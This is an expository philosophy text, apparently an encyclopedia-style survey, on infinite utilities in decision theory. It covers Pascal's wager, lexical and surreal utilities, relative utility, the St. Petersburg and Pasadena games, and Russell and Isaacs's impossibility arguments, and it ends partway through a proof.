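Hájek argues that someone who goes for a beer instead of thinking about God still has some chance of ending up as a believer, and so does someone who practises devil worship. If the agent gives a positive probability to becoming a believer whatever she does, every action has infinite expected utility. Every choice is then as good as every other, and practical reasoning is useless. Hájek concludes that decision theory cannot use infinite utility of this kind.

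*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* defends Pascal against the objection. One possible defence is that if the coin lands tails, the agent faces the same wager again. If she tosses once a day, she has a 99.9% chance of wagering for God within ten days. But expected utility gives her no reason to toss again rather than go for a beer, because both options have a value of ∞.

The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between acts that can win the same prize by choosing the one more likely to win it. This rules out the coin toss. Bartha finds the principle plausible but says it looks ad hoc unless it follows from a systematic account of preference. For finite prizes it follows from the usual axioms, but an agent who uses plain ∞ violates Independence as well as continuity. She prefers 1 to 0 but does not prefer an even chance of ∞ or 1 to an even chance of ∞ or 0.

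### Ties and gaps in infinite arithmetic

The same tie appears in *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020), which compares three coin tosses that all pay ∞ on heads. On tails, the first pays 10,000, the second pays nothing and the third pays −10,000. All three have an expected utility of ∞, although they clearly differ in value. The tie violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state of positive probability.

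If a gamble can end in an infinite gain or an infinite loss, its expected utility contains ∞ − ∞ and is undefined. Chen and Rubio consider a 90% chance of ∞ with a 10% chance of −∞, and the same gamble with the probabilities reversed. Most people would prefer the 90% chance of the gain, but expected utility provides no way to compare the two gambles.

Setting ∞ − ∞ equal to 0 would not help, because both gambles would then have the same value. The symbol ∞ also can't show how large the loss is relative to the gain. Someone who considers damnation exactly as bad as salvation is good could be indifferent to an even chance of either, while someone who considers it twice as bad would refuse the gamble. But 2 × (−∞) equals −∞, so damnation would have the same utility for both people.

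Minus infinity also arises in economics, where it is natural to set log 0 = −∞ when utility is the logarithm of wealth. Suppose one investment has a 99% chance of leaving the agent with $1 million and a 1% chance of leaving her with nothing, while another has a 50% chance of each. The expected utilities are

0.99 × log 1,000,000 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

and

0.50 × log 1,000,000 + 0.50 × (−∞) = −∞.

An agent who assigns infinitely negative utility to ruin must be indifferent between an investment with a 1% chance of ruin and one with a 50% chance. If she also has a safe option, she will reject both investments, which may be what the modeller intended. If every option carries some chance of ruin, she cannot use her utility function to choose among them.

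The infinite penalty applies only at exactly zero. Suppose she has $100,000 and can gamble for $1 million. The largest chance of losing that she will accept depends on what losing would leave her with:

| Wealth after losing | Largest acceptable chance of losing |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| One cent | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| A millionth of a cent | 1/14, or about 7% |
| Nothing | 0 |

She will risk being left with a millionth of a cent, which is practically nothing, but she refuses to risk being left with exactly zero. That refusal reflects the formula more than any plausible attitude to poverty. Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026), in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, avoid the problem by assuming positive income in their model of household saving, which they illustrate partly with log utility.

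### Lexical priority

The investor could instead minimise the chance of ruin first, and compare expected log wealth only between options with the same chance of ruin. She would then prefer the 1% chance of ruin to the 50% chance. This approach, called lexical priority, also gives Schlesinger's rule the systematic basis that Bartha asked for.

A lexical agent's utility is a list of numbers. To compare two gambles, we average each entry separately and then compare the averages in dictionary order, by the first entry in which they differ. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that any agent who satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity has a utility of this kind. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his theorem as saying that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and Independence exactly when the expected values of some finite list,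 compared in this order, rank all gambles correctly. If continuity also holds, a single number is enough. A finite list suffices when there are finitely many outcomes, but an endless series of outcomes, each infinitely better than the one before, would need an endless list.

Independence still holds because mixing the same third option into two gambles multiplies the difference in every entry by the same positive probability. The gambles therefore still first differ at the same entry, and the difference there has the same sign.

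We can rescale each entry, change its zero, or add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one without changing how the lists rank gambles. For example, (x, y) and (x, y + 1,000x) rank all gambles the same way, because y matters only when x is equal. Comparing the second entries of two gambles is therefore meaningless when their first entries differ.

To see how strict this ranking is, suppose an agent cares first about surviving an illness and then about money. One treatment gives her a 0.9 chance of survival and comes with $10 billion. Another gives her a 0.9000001 chance and comes with nothing. The expected values are

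(0.9, 10,000,000,000) and (0.9000001, 0).

She chooses the second treatment, and no larger payment would change her mind. An agent who valued survival at $10 trillion, with utility proportional to money, would instead take the $10 billion, because the extra 0.0000001 chance of survival would be worth $1 million to that agent.

In practice, the lexical agent behaves almost exactly like someone who cares only about survival. Almost everything she does changes her chance of survival by some tiny amount, including driving to work or going out to buy bread. Her interest in money can affect her choice only if two options give exactly the same chance of survival. If the chances can take any value in a range, an exact tie has probability zero.

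One way to give the second good more influence is to ignore small differences in the first. Suppose she treats chances of survival that differ by less than one in a million as equal, and considers these options:

| Option | Chance of survival | Money |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5000000 | $3,000 |
| B | 0.5000006 | $2,000 |
| C | 0.5000012 | $1,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the chances differ by no more than the margin and the first option pays more. But she prefers C to A, because their chances differ by more than the margin. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Rounding every chance to six decimal places avoids the cycle, but then a tiny difference in chance can outweigh any amount of money if it crosses a rounding boundary.

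A lexical ranking can even lack an ordinal utility. Suppose an outcome can contain any real amount x of one good and any real amount y of another, and y matters only when two outcomes have the same x. Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function represents this ranking. A single infinitely good outcome does not cause this problem if we are ranking only sure outcomes, because we can number salvation, a holiday and a toothache 3, 2 and 1.

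For each x, the outcome (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so a utility function would need a separate interval of values for every real number x. This is impossible by the counting argument behind Basu and Mitra's later theorem about infinite streams. The ranking also violates the condition in Debreu's theorem on continuous utility. Each outcome (1/n, 0) is better than (0, 1), but as n grows these outcomes converge to (0, 0), which is worse than (0, 1).

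### Lexical priority in step-by-step decisions

Shakerinava and colleagues extend lexical utility to Markov decision processes. In these models of step-by-step decisions, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The work concerns artificial agents for which some safety requirement should come before everything else.

Their "Safety First" axiom describes a disaster so bad that any positive chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. They assume that continuity holds among gambles with no chance of the disaster, and that the other three axioms hold for all gambles. The agent's utility is then a pair of numbers. A safe outcome has the value (0, v), where v is an ordinary utility, and the disaster has the value (−1, 0). A gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by probability, so its first entry is minus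 the chance of disaster. The agent prefers the gamble with the lower chance of disaster, and ranks equally safe gambles by the second entry, which is their expected utility.

For decisions over time, they add an axiom called Memorylessness. It says that each event either leaves the agent's ranking of what may follow unchanged or ends the matter, so that nothing later makes any difference. With this axiom, the value of a history is computed step by step. Suppose an event brings a reward r, and the events after it have the value (a, b). If the event does not end the matter, the history as a whole has the value

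(a, (1 + a)r + γb),

where γ is a positive multiplier that may depend on the event. The number 1 + a is the chance that no disaster follows. If the reward is 10 and there is a 20% chance of disaster later, the reward adds only 8, because a disaster has the same value whatever came before it.

In the illustration, an agent moves for four steps on a small map. From one starting point, going right offers a high reward but more danger, so the best plan is to go left. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the best plan is to go right for the reward. Such a tie can occur because the map uses only a few fixed probabilities, each equal to 0.1.

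They also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some fixed, non-random rule for choosing actions is best from every starting point. Constrained decision processes, which maximise reward subject to a limit on risk, lack this property. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of disaster and there are two plans, a safe one with a reward of 0 and one with a 2% chance of disaster and a reward of 100. The best permitted choice is to toss a coin between them, which gives a 1% chance of disaster and an expected reward of 50. The coin toss is then better than either plan, which violates Independence. Lexical priority satisfies Independence, although it violates continuity.

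The proof assumes that the agent discounts every entry in the list, but in the safety case just described, the chance of disaster carries over from step to step without a discount. If the process never ends and every available plan has at least a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step, disaster is eventually certain under all of them. Without a discount, a plan with a 0.1% risk at each step then ties with one that has a 50% risk, much as happens for the investor with log utility. Discounting the first entry breaks the tie in favour of later disasters, but then an earlier disaster counts as worse than a later one.

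Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical objectives are suitable only when one goal cannot be traded for another, which may be uncommon in practice.

### Hyperreal and surreal utilities

We can combine the entries of a lexical list (x, y) into a single number, xω + y, where ω is an infinite number. The treatments in the earlier example then have the values 0.9ω + 10,000,000,000 and 0.9000001ω. The second is greater, because the extra 0.0000001ω is infinite and so exceeds 10,000,000,000.

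Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves that lexical and hyperreal utilities are equivalent for a finite hierarchy of outcomes in which the slightest chance of a higher outcome is better than anything below it. The same axioms yield either a lexical list or a hyperreal utility that gives the outcomes the values ω, ω², ω³ and so on. Herzberg's example is military strategy, in which a commander should risk nearly everything to win a war and all supplies to conserve manpower. A commander with exactly these preferences would sacrifice the whole army for the slightest increase in the chance of victory, so real commanders probably do not have them.

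Hájek and others have used John Conway's surreal numbers for the same purpose. Each surreal number lies between two sets of numbers constructed earlier, with every member of the left set below every member of the right set. Two empty sets give 0. A left set containing only 0 and an empty right set give 1. A left set containing 0, 1, 2 and so on and an empty right set give ω. A left set containing only 0 and a right set containing 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on give the infinitesimal 1/ω. This construction makes no arbitrary choices, unlike that of the hyperreals, which depends on a choice of ultrafilter.

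In this system ½ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω − ω is 0. If salvation has a utility of ω and God exists with probability 0.001, the options in Pascal's wager have these expected utilities:

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Wager for God | 0.001ω + 9.99 |
| Toss a coin | 0.0005ω + 14.9875 |
| Wager against God | 19.985 |

The coin toss is now worse than wagering for God, and so is any other act that makes the agent less likely to wager for God. Chen and Rubio's coin tosses are also ranked correctly, with values of ½ω + 5,000, ½ω and ½ω − 5,000.

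Hájek accepts that surreal utility makes the argument valid but denies that it captures what Pascal meant. Pascal thought that nothing could be better than salvation, and that adding a unit to infinity changes nothing. But in the surreal numbers, ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² exceeds ω by the same factor as ω exceeds 1. Hájek therefore poses a dilemma. If halving the value of salvation leaves it unchanged, the coin toss defeats the argument. If halving reduces the value, he thinks that adding to it must increase it, and then salvation is far from the best thing possible.

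Chen and Rubio reply that the existence of a larger number does not imply that any outcome is that good. The numbers only represent preferences, so we could give an apple a utility of 1 and salvation ω, or an apple ω and salvation ω², without changing any choice. This answers the worry about ω², because an agent who considers nothing infinitely better than salvation need not use any larger infinity. The reply does not show that salvation with an apple is better than salvation alone. Chen and Rubio doubt that anyone could rationally be indifferent between the two, but Pascal apparently was.

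Lehmann's theory avoids the dilemma by counting one positive number as larger than another only if the difference is at least some positive real fraction of the larger number. On this rule ω + 1 ties with ω, because the difference is an infinitesimal fraction, while ω still exceeds ½ω. But the rule violates Independence. In Lehmann's example, someone hoping to win a holiday in Hawaii does not care whether the losing tickets also come with a free magazine, although she would prefer the magazine to nothing. She also violates statewise dominance, because she would not object if someone removed the magazine from the losing tickets.

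### What the surreal theorem covers

Chen and Rubio prove a surreal version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It keeps completeness and transitivity but restates continuity and Independence to allow surreal probabilities. If salvation is worth the infinite surreal number ω, an ordinary good is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, then no real probability of salvation is exactly as good as the ordinary good, but a probability of 1/ω is, because 1/ω × ω = 1.

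The theorem therefore requires the agent to compare gambles with infinitesimal probabilities. To explain what these might mean, Chen and Rubio describe Rene, who is offered a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Rene accepts the ticket but would not pay any positive price for it. If the prize is $10, the chance of winning must be greater than zero and smaller than any positive real number. The example makes sense of infinitesimal probabilities in an infinite lottery, but it is less clear why anyone would assign one when there are only a few possibilities, which is the case the theorem covers.

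The theorem applies to what Chen and Rubio call a finite space of lotteries. This probably means gambles over finitely many outcomes, since the axioms refer to every mixture of two gambles, and there are infinitely many mixtures. Chen and Rubio leave infinite sets of states to later work. Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs have since shown that no such exotic value fits the St. Petersburg gamble, which has infinitely many possible prizes.

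Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, allow infinitely many states but give every outcome an ordinary finite utility. Only gambles can have infinite or infinitesimal values. Roughly, they call an agent's preferences coherent if no finite combination of trades she accepts leaves her worse off without compensation. They show that complete preferences over a suitably rich set of gambles are coherent exactly when some expectation represents them, with values in a number system that extends the reals.

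Molnar describes a bet that costs the agent $1,000 if a die comes to rest on its edge and pays nothing otherwise. If the die has probability 0 of landing on its edge, expected utility makes her indifferent to the bet, although she can only lose money. Giving that outcome a positive infinitesimal probability can explain why she should refuse. But Pedersen and Alexander's expectation obeys the usual rules only for finite sums, so it provides no way to calculate the value of a gamble from infinitely many possible prizes.

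The surreal theory also handles rival gods, an objection to Pascal that dates back to Diderot. Chen and Rubio consider an agent who takes three gods seriously:

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Athena | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

With plain infinities, every row would contain ∞ − ∞. With surreals, if the probabilities of the columns are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, following Zeus has a value of 0.7ω + 10 and atheism has a value of −0.1ω + 10. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, following Zeus has a value of 0.1ω + 50 and atheism has a value of 0.3ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is coherent but that people must still weigh the evidence.

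The most probable god may be the wrong one to follow. In another of their examples, Zeus has a probability of 0.6 and Athena 0.4. Either would reward good followers with ω² and bad followers with ω, and would punish everyone else with −ω. The agent expects to be a bad follower of Zeus and a good follower of Athena. Her chance of winning ω² is 0.1 if she follows Zeus and 0.3 if she follows Athena, so she should follow Athena.

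Very large finite utilities give results similar to infinite ones, but Chen and Rubio describe an agent for whom they don't. Theresa assigns a probability of 0.6 to Odin and 0.4 to Ra, and both offer an equally good afterlife. Her utility is proportional to money, but no sum would persuade her to follow Ra. If salvation had a finite utility n, a sum worth more than 0.2n would persuade her. If its utility is ω, the difference in expected utility is 0.2ω, which is more than any finite sum is worth.

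They admit, however, that if the two probabilities differed by only 1/ω, the difference in expected utility would be 1, and a modest bribe would persuade Theresa. An agent who refused all bribes even then would violate the surreal continuity axiom. Giving salvation a larger infinite utility would not solve the problem, because for any such utility there is an infinitesimal small enough to cancel it.

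### Relative utility

Bartha proposes to keep the ordinary infinity symbol but use it only for ratios. Recall the traveller for whom Bangkok was three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, whatever zero and unit we chose. Bartha calls such a ratio a relative utility. It depends on three things: the option we are assessing, the option we compare it with, and a baseline. If all utilities are finite, the relative utility of A to B from the baseline Z is

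(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

We can also derive this ratio from preferences between gambles, without assigning a utility to any outcome. A gamble with an even chance of salvation or the baseline has a relative utility of ½ compared with salvation. An ordinary good has a relative utility of 0 compared with salvation, because the agent prefers every positive chance of salvation to it. Conversely, salvation has a relative utility of ∞ compared with the ordinary good.

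If God exists with probability 0.001, wagering for God has a relative utility of 0.001 compared with salvation, the coin toss has 0.0005, and wagering against God has 0. This ranks the options correctly without multiplying any probability by ∞. Relative utility also avoids Hájek's dilemma. Measured from an ordinary baseline, salvation with an apple has a relative utility of 1 compared with salvation alone, so adding the apple doesn't change the relative utility, but halving the chance of salvation still halves it.

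But no single set of ratios can guide all of an agent's choices. Compared with salvation, a good meal and a bad one both have a relative utility of 0, so to choose between them she has to compare them with another finite good. She must switch standards in this way whenever salvation is not at stake, much as a lexical agent moves on to the next entry in the list.

In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy objects that relative utilities rule out infinitesimal probabilities by assumption. He argues that if infinite utilities are acceptable, infinitesimal probabilities should be just as acceptable. The objection is serious for defenders of the wager because, if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed, an atheist can assign one to God's existence and resist the argument without being certain that God does not exist. If that probability is 1/ω, a reward of ω adds only 1 to the expected utility of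 believing.

### Choosing between the methods

The table shows how the methods treat four comparisons. The "prize" is an outcome infinitely better than any ordinary good.

| Comparison | Plain ∞ | Lexical list | Surreal utility | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, or an even chance of it | Equal | The prize is better | ω and ½ω | 1 and ½ |
| The prize, or the prize and $10 | Equal | The prize and $10 is better | ω and ω + 10 | Ratio of 1 from an ordinary baseline |
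| Nothing, or an even chance of the prize or an equally large loss | No verdict | Equal | Both 0 | Both halfway from the loss to the prize |
| An ordinary good worth 1, or a 1/ω chance of the prize | No verdict | No verdict if entries are real numbers | Equal | Excluded |

Plain ∞ is adequate only if at most one option has any chance of an infinite outcome. When probabilities are real numbers and the hierarchy of goods is finite, lexical lists and surreal utilities can represent the same preferences. A list is easier to interpret, while a single number allows ordinary algebra. The two approaches differ when probabilities can be infinitesimal. With a surreal utility, a small enough chance of the prize can then be outweighed by ordinary goods. A lexical list with surreal entries still ranks any chance of the prize above ordinary goods, so it can represent an agent in Theresa's position who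 refuses every bribe.

We don't need any of these methods to describe a finite record of choices. Suppose an agent has chosen lexically between certain pairs of options. Among the pairs that differ in the chance of the prize, let d be the smallest difference in that chance, and let M be the largest difference in the expected amount of the lesser good. Any finite utility for the prize greater than M/d reproduces every choice. If d is 0.0000001 and M is 1,000, any utility above 10 billion is enough. A new choice with a smaller difference in probability or a larger amount of the lesser good could be inconsistent with the utility we picked, but a larger finite utility would then fit. We can therefore never establish from choices alone that an agent values something infinitely rather than very highly.

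## Gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined

If every outcome has a finite utility but the utilities have no upper limit, some gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes have an infinite expected utility, and others have an undefined one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not rank these gambles because it covers only those with finitely many possible outcomes.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

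Nicolas Bernoulli described the best-known example in a letter of 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, she receives a prize with utility 2ⁿ. Her expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

She will almost certainly get a modest prize. She has a three-quarters chance of getting no more than 4, and a one in 512 chance of getting more than 1,000. The expected utility is infinite because each doubling of the prize exactly offsets the halving of its probability.

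In Bernoulli's version the prizes were sums of money, and diminishing marginal utility can make the expected utility finite. With utility log x, a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has utility n log 2, and the expected utility is 2 log 2, which is the utility of $4. But if the prizes are 2^(2ⁿ) dollars, their logarithms double with each toss and the expected utility is infinite again. The same construction works for any utility function without an upper bound, because for every n there is a prize with utility of at least 2ⁿ.

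The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the gamble is not strictly a paradox, since no contradiction follows from it, but it seems absurd that a rational person should give up everything she owns for one play. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) doubt that such reactions are reliable. They cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would to save 2,000. People this insensitive to large numbers may also misjudge a gamble whose value comes entirely from enormous prizes.

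A more serious problem is that expected utility doesn't distinguish between gambles whose expectation is ∞. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg gamble after every possible sequence of tosses, so it is always better, yet both have an expected utility of ∞. A gamble with a 1% chance of playing the St. Petersburg gamble and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture also has an expected utility of ∞.

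The continuity axiom also fails if we extend it to such gambles. A mixture of the St. Petersburg gamble and an outcome with utility 2 has infinite expected utility if the gamble has any positive probability, and an expected utility of 2 if its probability is zero. So no mixture of the two is exactly as good as an outcome with utility 4.

### The Pasadena and Altadena games

The St. Petersburg sum at least grows in one direction. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations* (2004), rewards alternate with penalties. If the first heads comes on toss n, the payoff in units of utility is

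(−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n.

The table gives the first six payoffs, together with those of the Altadena game, which pays one unit more in every state.

| Toss of first heads | Probability | Pasadena payoff | Probability × Pasadena payoff | Altadena payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.67 | 1/3 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 6.4 | 1/5 | 7.4 |
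| 6 | 1/64 | −10.67 | −1/6 | −9.67 |

If we add the products in the order of the tosses, we get

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + … = log 2, or about 0.693.

Now suppose we take the same terms in a different order, with two negative terms after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term of the original series still appears exactly once. Combining each positive term with the negative term just after it gives

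1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …,

which is half the original series, term by term. The sum is now about 0.347.

We can obtain any other total in a similar way. To reach 100, we add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below, then positive terms again, and so on. We can always cross 100 again because the positive terms and the negative terms each have an infinite sum. The terms also shrink towards zero, so the total overshoots by less and less and converges to 100. If we instead add one negative term each time the positive terms raise the total by 1, the total grows without limit.

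The value of a gamble should not depend on the order in which its outcomes are listed. Mathematicians therefore treat an expectation as defined only if the positive terms or the negative terms have a finite sum. In the Pasadena game both sums are infinite, so its expectation is undefined.

One could reply that the tosses happen in a definite order, so we should add the terms in that order and value the game at log 2. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations in Order*, argues that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, and that the difficulty is that the game gets conflicting verdicts, not that it gets none. Nover and Hájek deny that any order is privileged. For example, the coin could be replaced by a single spin of a wheel whose segments cover 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the rim. The payoffs and their probabilities would be the same, but no result would come before any other.

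Adding the terms in the order of the tosses would not settle every case either. With payoffs of 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and its running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Baker presents what he calls the Alternating St. Petersburg Game as the genuine paradox.

The Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game in every state, so statewise dominance ranks it higher. But its expectation is undefined too, so someone who goes only by expected utility has no reason to choose it. Colyvan suggested that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed, which Hájek and Nover dispute in *Perplexing expectations* (2006). Even if that question has no answer, the question of which game is better surely does, and this makes the lack of a value harder to dismiss.

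Terrence Fine proved that the usual axioms are compatible with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games. An agent could value them at 10, 5 and 1 respectively, and so prefer the Pasadena game to the other two, even though both always pay at least as much. The axioms connect the values of gambles only through finite mixtures, and no finite mixture of simple gambles is equivalent to any of these games. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, treat Fine's result as a refutation of the standard theory and call for new axioms.

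Statewise dominance, the obvious candidate, rules out the perverse ranking, but it also rules out assigning any finite value to the St. Petersburg gamble.

### Why no outcome is exactly as good as the gamble

Russell and Isaacs ask what the gamble is worth to an agent they call Lin. Her utility is proportional to money, she ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and she respects statewise dominance even when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. They argue as follows:

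1. For any n, consider a shortened version of the gamble that pays nothing if the first n tosses are all tails. It has n possible prizes, each of which adds $1 to the average, so it is worth $n to Lin. The full ticket pays the same if heads comes within n tosses and more if it doesn't. So she prefers the ticket to $n, whatever n is.
2. Suppose she already has something better than any finite sum of money, such as a priceless work of art or true love. The ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum. Whatever the coin does, she would do better to keep what she has than to exchange it for the ticket.
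3. Every outcome is either no better than some finite sum or better than all of them. If it is no better than some finite sum, it is worse than the ticket. If it is better than all of them, it is better than the ticket. No outcome is exactly as good as the ticket.

We can't imagine an outcome equal in value to the St. Petersburg ticket, because the argument would apply to that outcome too. By contrast, a one-in-six chance of a dollar is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and although no coin has that value, we can easily imagine one.

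Using infinite numbers as utilities fails for the same reason. If we assign the infinite hyperreal ω to the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, an outcome with utility ω ties with a ticket that is certain to yield less than ω. Any smaller infinite number has the same problem, and no finite number is large enough. Surreal utilities have the same problem. They can represent a preference for salvation over every finite good, but not Lin's attitude to this ticket.

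None of this shows that Lin is mistaken. She can still compare the ticket with every sure outcome, and someone might conclude that the mistake is trying to assign a utility to every gamble. Russell and Isaacs argue separately that her preferences serve her badly.

### Two tickets and a wasted journey

Lin has a St. Petersburg ticket, A. Someone across town offers her $100 and another St. Petersburg ticket, B, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for A. The round trip costs $50. Both tickets offer the same chances, so B plus $50 looks better than A, and Lin sets off.

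On the doorstep she learns that B's first heads came on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16 and trading would now bring her $116. Her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

She had three plans to choose from:

| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | A |
| Go and trade | B + $50 |
| Go and keep A | A − $50 |

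Lin left home because she preferred trading to staying. But any result for B would have changed her mind, since every result is finite. She was therefore certain to leave home and keep A, which is $50 worse than staying at home however the coins land. The story assumes that she prefers B + $50 to A. If she doesn't, she must prefer A + $50 to B, and we can tell the same story with the tickets swapped.

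Lin could avoid this loss by predicting her change of mind and staying at home, but foresight can also cost her money. Suppose B's owner will visit her unless she pays $50 to prevent it. During the visit she would learn A's result and could then pay $100 to exchange A for B. She knows she would make the exchange, because A's result would be worth only a finite sum. She would then have B − $100, which she now considers worse than A − $50, so she pays to prevent the visit. She could have kept A and saved the $50 by letting the owner visit and declining the exchange.

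If Lin could bind herself to a plan, she would escape both losses. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up on decision theory, because the theory would then guide her only in one special decision at the outset. That seems too harsh, since making a plan and keeping to it is a familiar way to deal with a predictable change of mind. But keeping to the plan does mean acting on the doorstep against a preference she still holds.

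### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

The losses arise because Lin's preferences given new information do not fit her preferences without it. She violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any finite or countably infinite list of events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which will occur. If B is at least as good as A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better than A given at least one event, then B is better overall.

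If we allow only finite lists, this is essentially Savage's Sure Thing Principle, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. It compares two options that may both still be uncertain once we know which event has occurred, and unlike statewise dominance, it doesn't require B to turn out at least as well as A.

Lin can't satisfy the principle. She prefers B given any particular result for A, and she prefers A given any particular result for B, so the principle requires her to prefer each to the other overall.

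The principle would force Lin into even stranger preferences. Let C be a ticket that gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a new St. Petersburg gamble and nothing otherwise. Shortening that gamble to n tosses leaves C worth n/1,000 dollars, which exceeds any given sum if n is large enough. So Lin prefers C to any result that A could have, and the principle implies that C is better than A. That is absurd, because C gives only a small chance of the kind of gamble that A gives for certain.

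Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts Savage's principle for the usual reasons should also accept the countable version. One reason is that people who violate Savage's principle can follow plans that are certain to be worse than others available to them. Lin's journey is an example with an infinite list of events. Such lists are ordinary, since someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything she might see.

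The value of information provides another reason. Under ideal conditions, someone who maximises expected utility never does better by remaining ignorant before choosing. But Lin would rather commit to trading than learn B's result first. Suppose a friend with the same beliefs and utilities has learned the result and may tell her only what to do, not what he learned. He will advise her to keep A whatever the result. She can predict this advice, yet before setting out she still prefers to commit to trading.

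Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, deny that rationality requires an agent to coordinate choices made at different times. On this view, Lin today and Lin tomorrow are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can both choose rationally and still both lose. Each of Lin's choices is then reasonable at the time, and her overall loss does not make her irrational, just as Arntzenius and colleagues did not judge Eve irrational for losing the Garden.

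The reply works equally well against Savage's own principle, at least when the defence of that principle rests on the same kind of loss. Russell and Isaacs add that they don't need a rule about coordinating choices over time. They can compare what Lin now endorses doing if she learns B's result with what she now endorses doing without learning it.

Infinity matters more in cases like Satan's Apple, where every plan is worse than some other plan, so choosing one that is worse than another is unavoidable and hardly blameworthy. Lin, however, could stay at home. In every state, that is better than what she ends up with, and no other plan is better than staying at home in every state.

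Russell and Isaacs acknowledge, however, that some arguments for Savage's finite principle do not extend so easily to the countable one, including arguments from long-run results and from sets of bets that an agent would accept all at once. Someone who relies on those arguments can accept the finite principle and reject the countable one. She could also restrict the countable principle to exclude gambles that are better than all their possible outcomes, but she would then need a reason for the restriction beyond its usefulness.

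### Two impossibility proofs

It may seem that Lin gets into trouble because her utility is a number proportional to money. A conflict of the same kind follows from much less. We need only a relation of strict preference among gambles, including those with infinitely many possible outcomes. The relation need not be complete or transitive. As before, a gamble amounts to a list of outcomes with their probabilities, so two descriptions that give the same outcomes the same probabilities describe the same gamble. The premises are:

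- Antisymmetry: an agent never has both A ≻ B and B ≻ A.
- Unbounded Utilities: there are an outcome Z and an endless list of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that ½Z + ½X₁ ≻ Z, ½Z + ½X₂ ≻ X₁, ½Z + ½X₃ ≻ X₂, and so on. Relative to Z, each outcome on the list is more than twice as good as the one before.
- Dominance: if B₁ ≻ A₁, B₂ ≻ A₂ and so on, and the probabilities p₁, p₂, … add up to 1, then p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + … ≻ p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + ….

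If utilities are available, Z could have utility 0 and the other outcomes 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The proof then has five steps:

1. Let G be the gamble ½Z + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₃ + ….
2. In G, replace Z with ½Z + ½X₁, replace X₁ with ½Z + ½X₂, replace X₂ with ½Z + ½X₃, and continue in this way. Call the result G′. It equals ½(½Z + ½X₁) + ¼(½Z + ½X₂) + ⅛(½Z + ½X₃) + ….
3. By Unbounded Utilities, every replacement is an improvement. By Dominance, G′ ≻ G.
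4. Multiply out the brackets in G′. The probability of Z is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, that of X₁ is 1/4, that of X₂ is 1/8, and so on. These are the probabilities in G, so G′ and G are the same gamble.
5. It follows that G ≻ G. Antisymmetry rules this out, because we may take both A and B in that premise to be G.

Someone might give up Dominance, since it compares two infinite mixtures part by part. The next proof uses a principle that compares a mixture with a single outcome, but it needs outcomes that are unboundedly bad as well as unboundedly good. It keeps Antisymmetry and replaces the other two premises:

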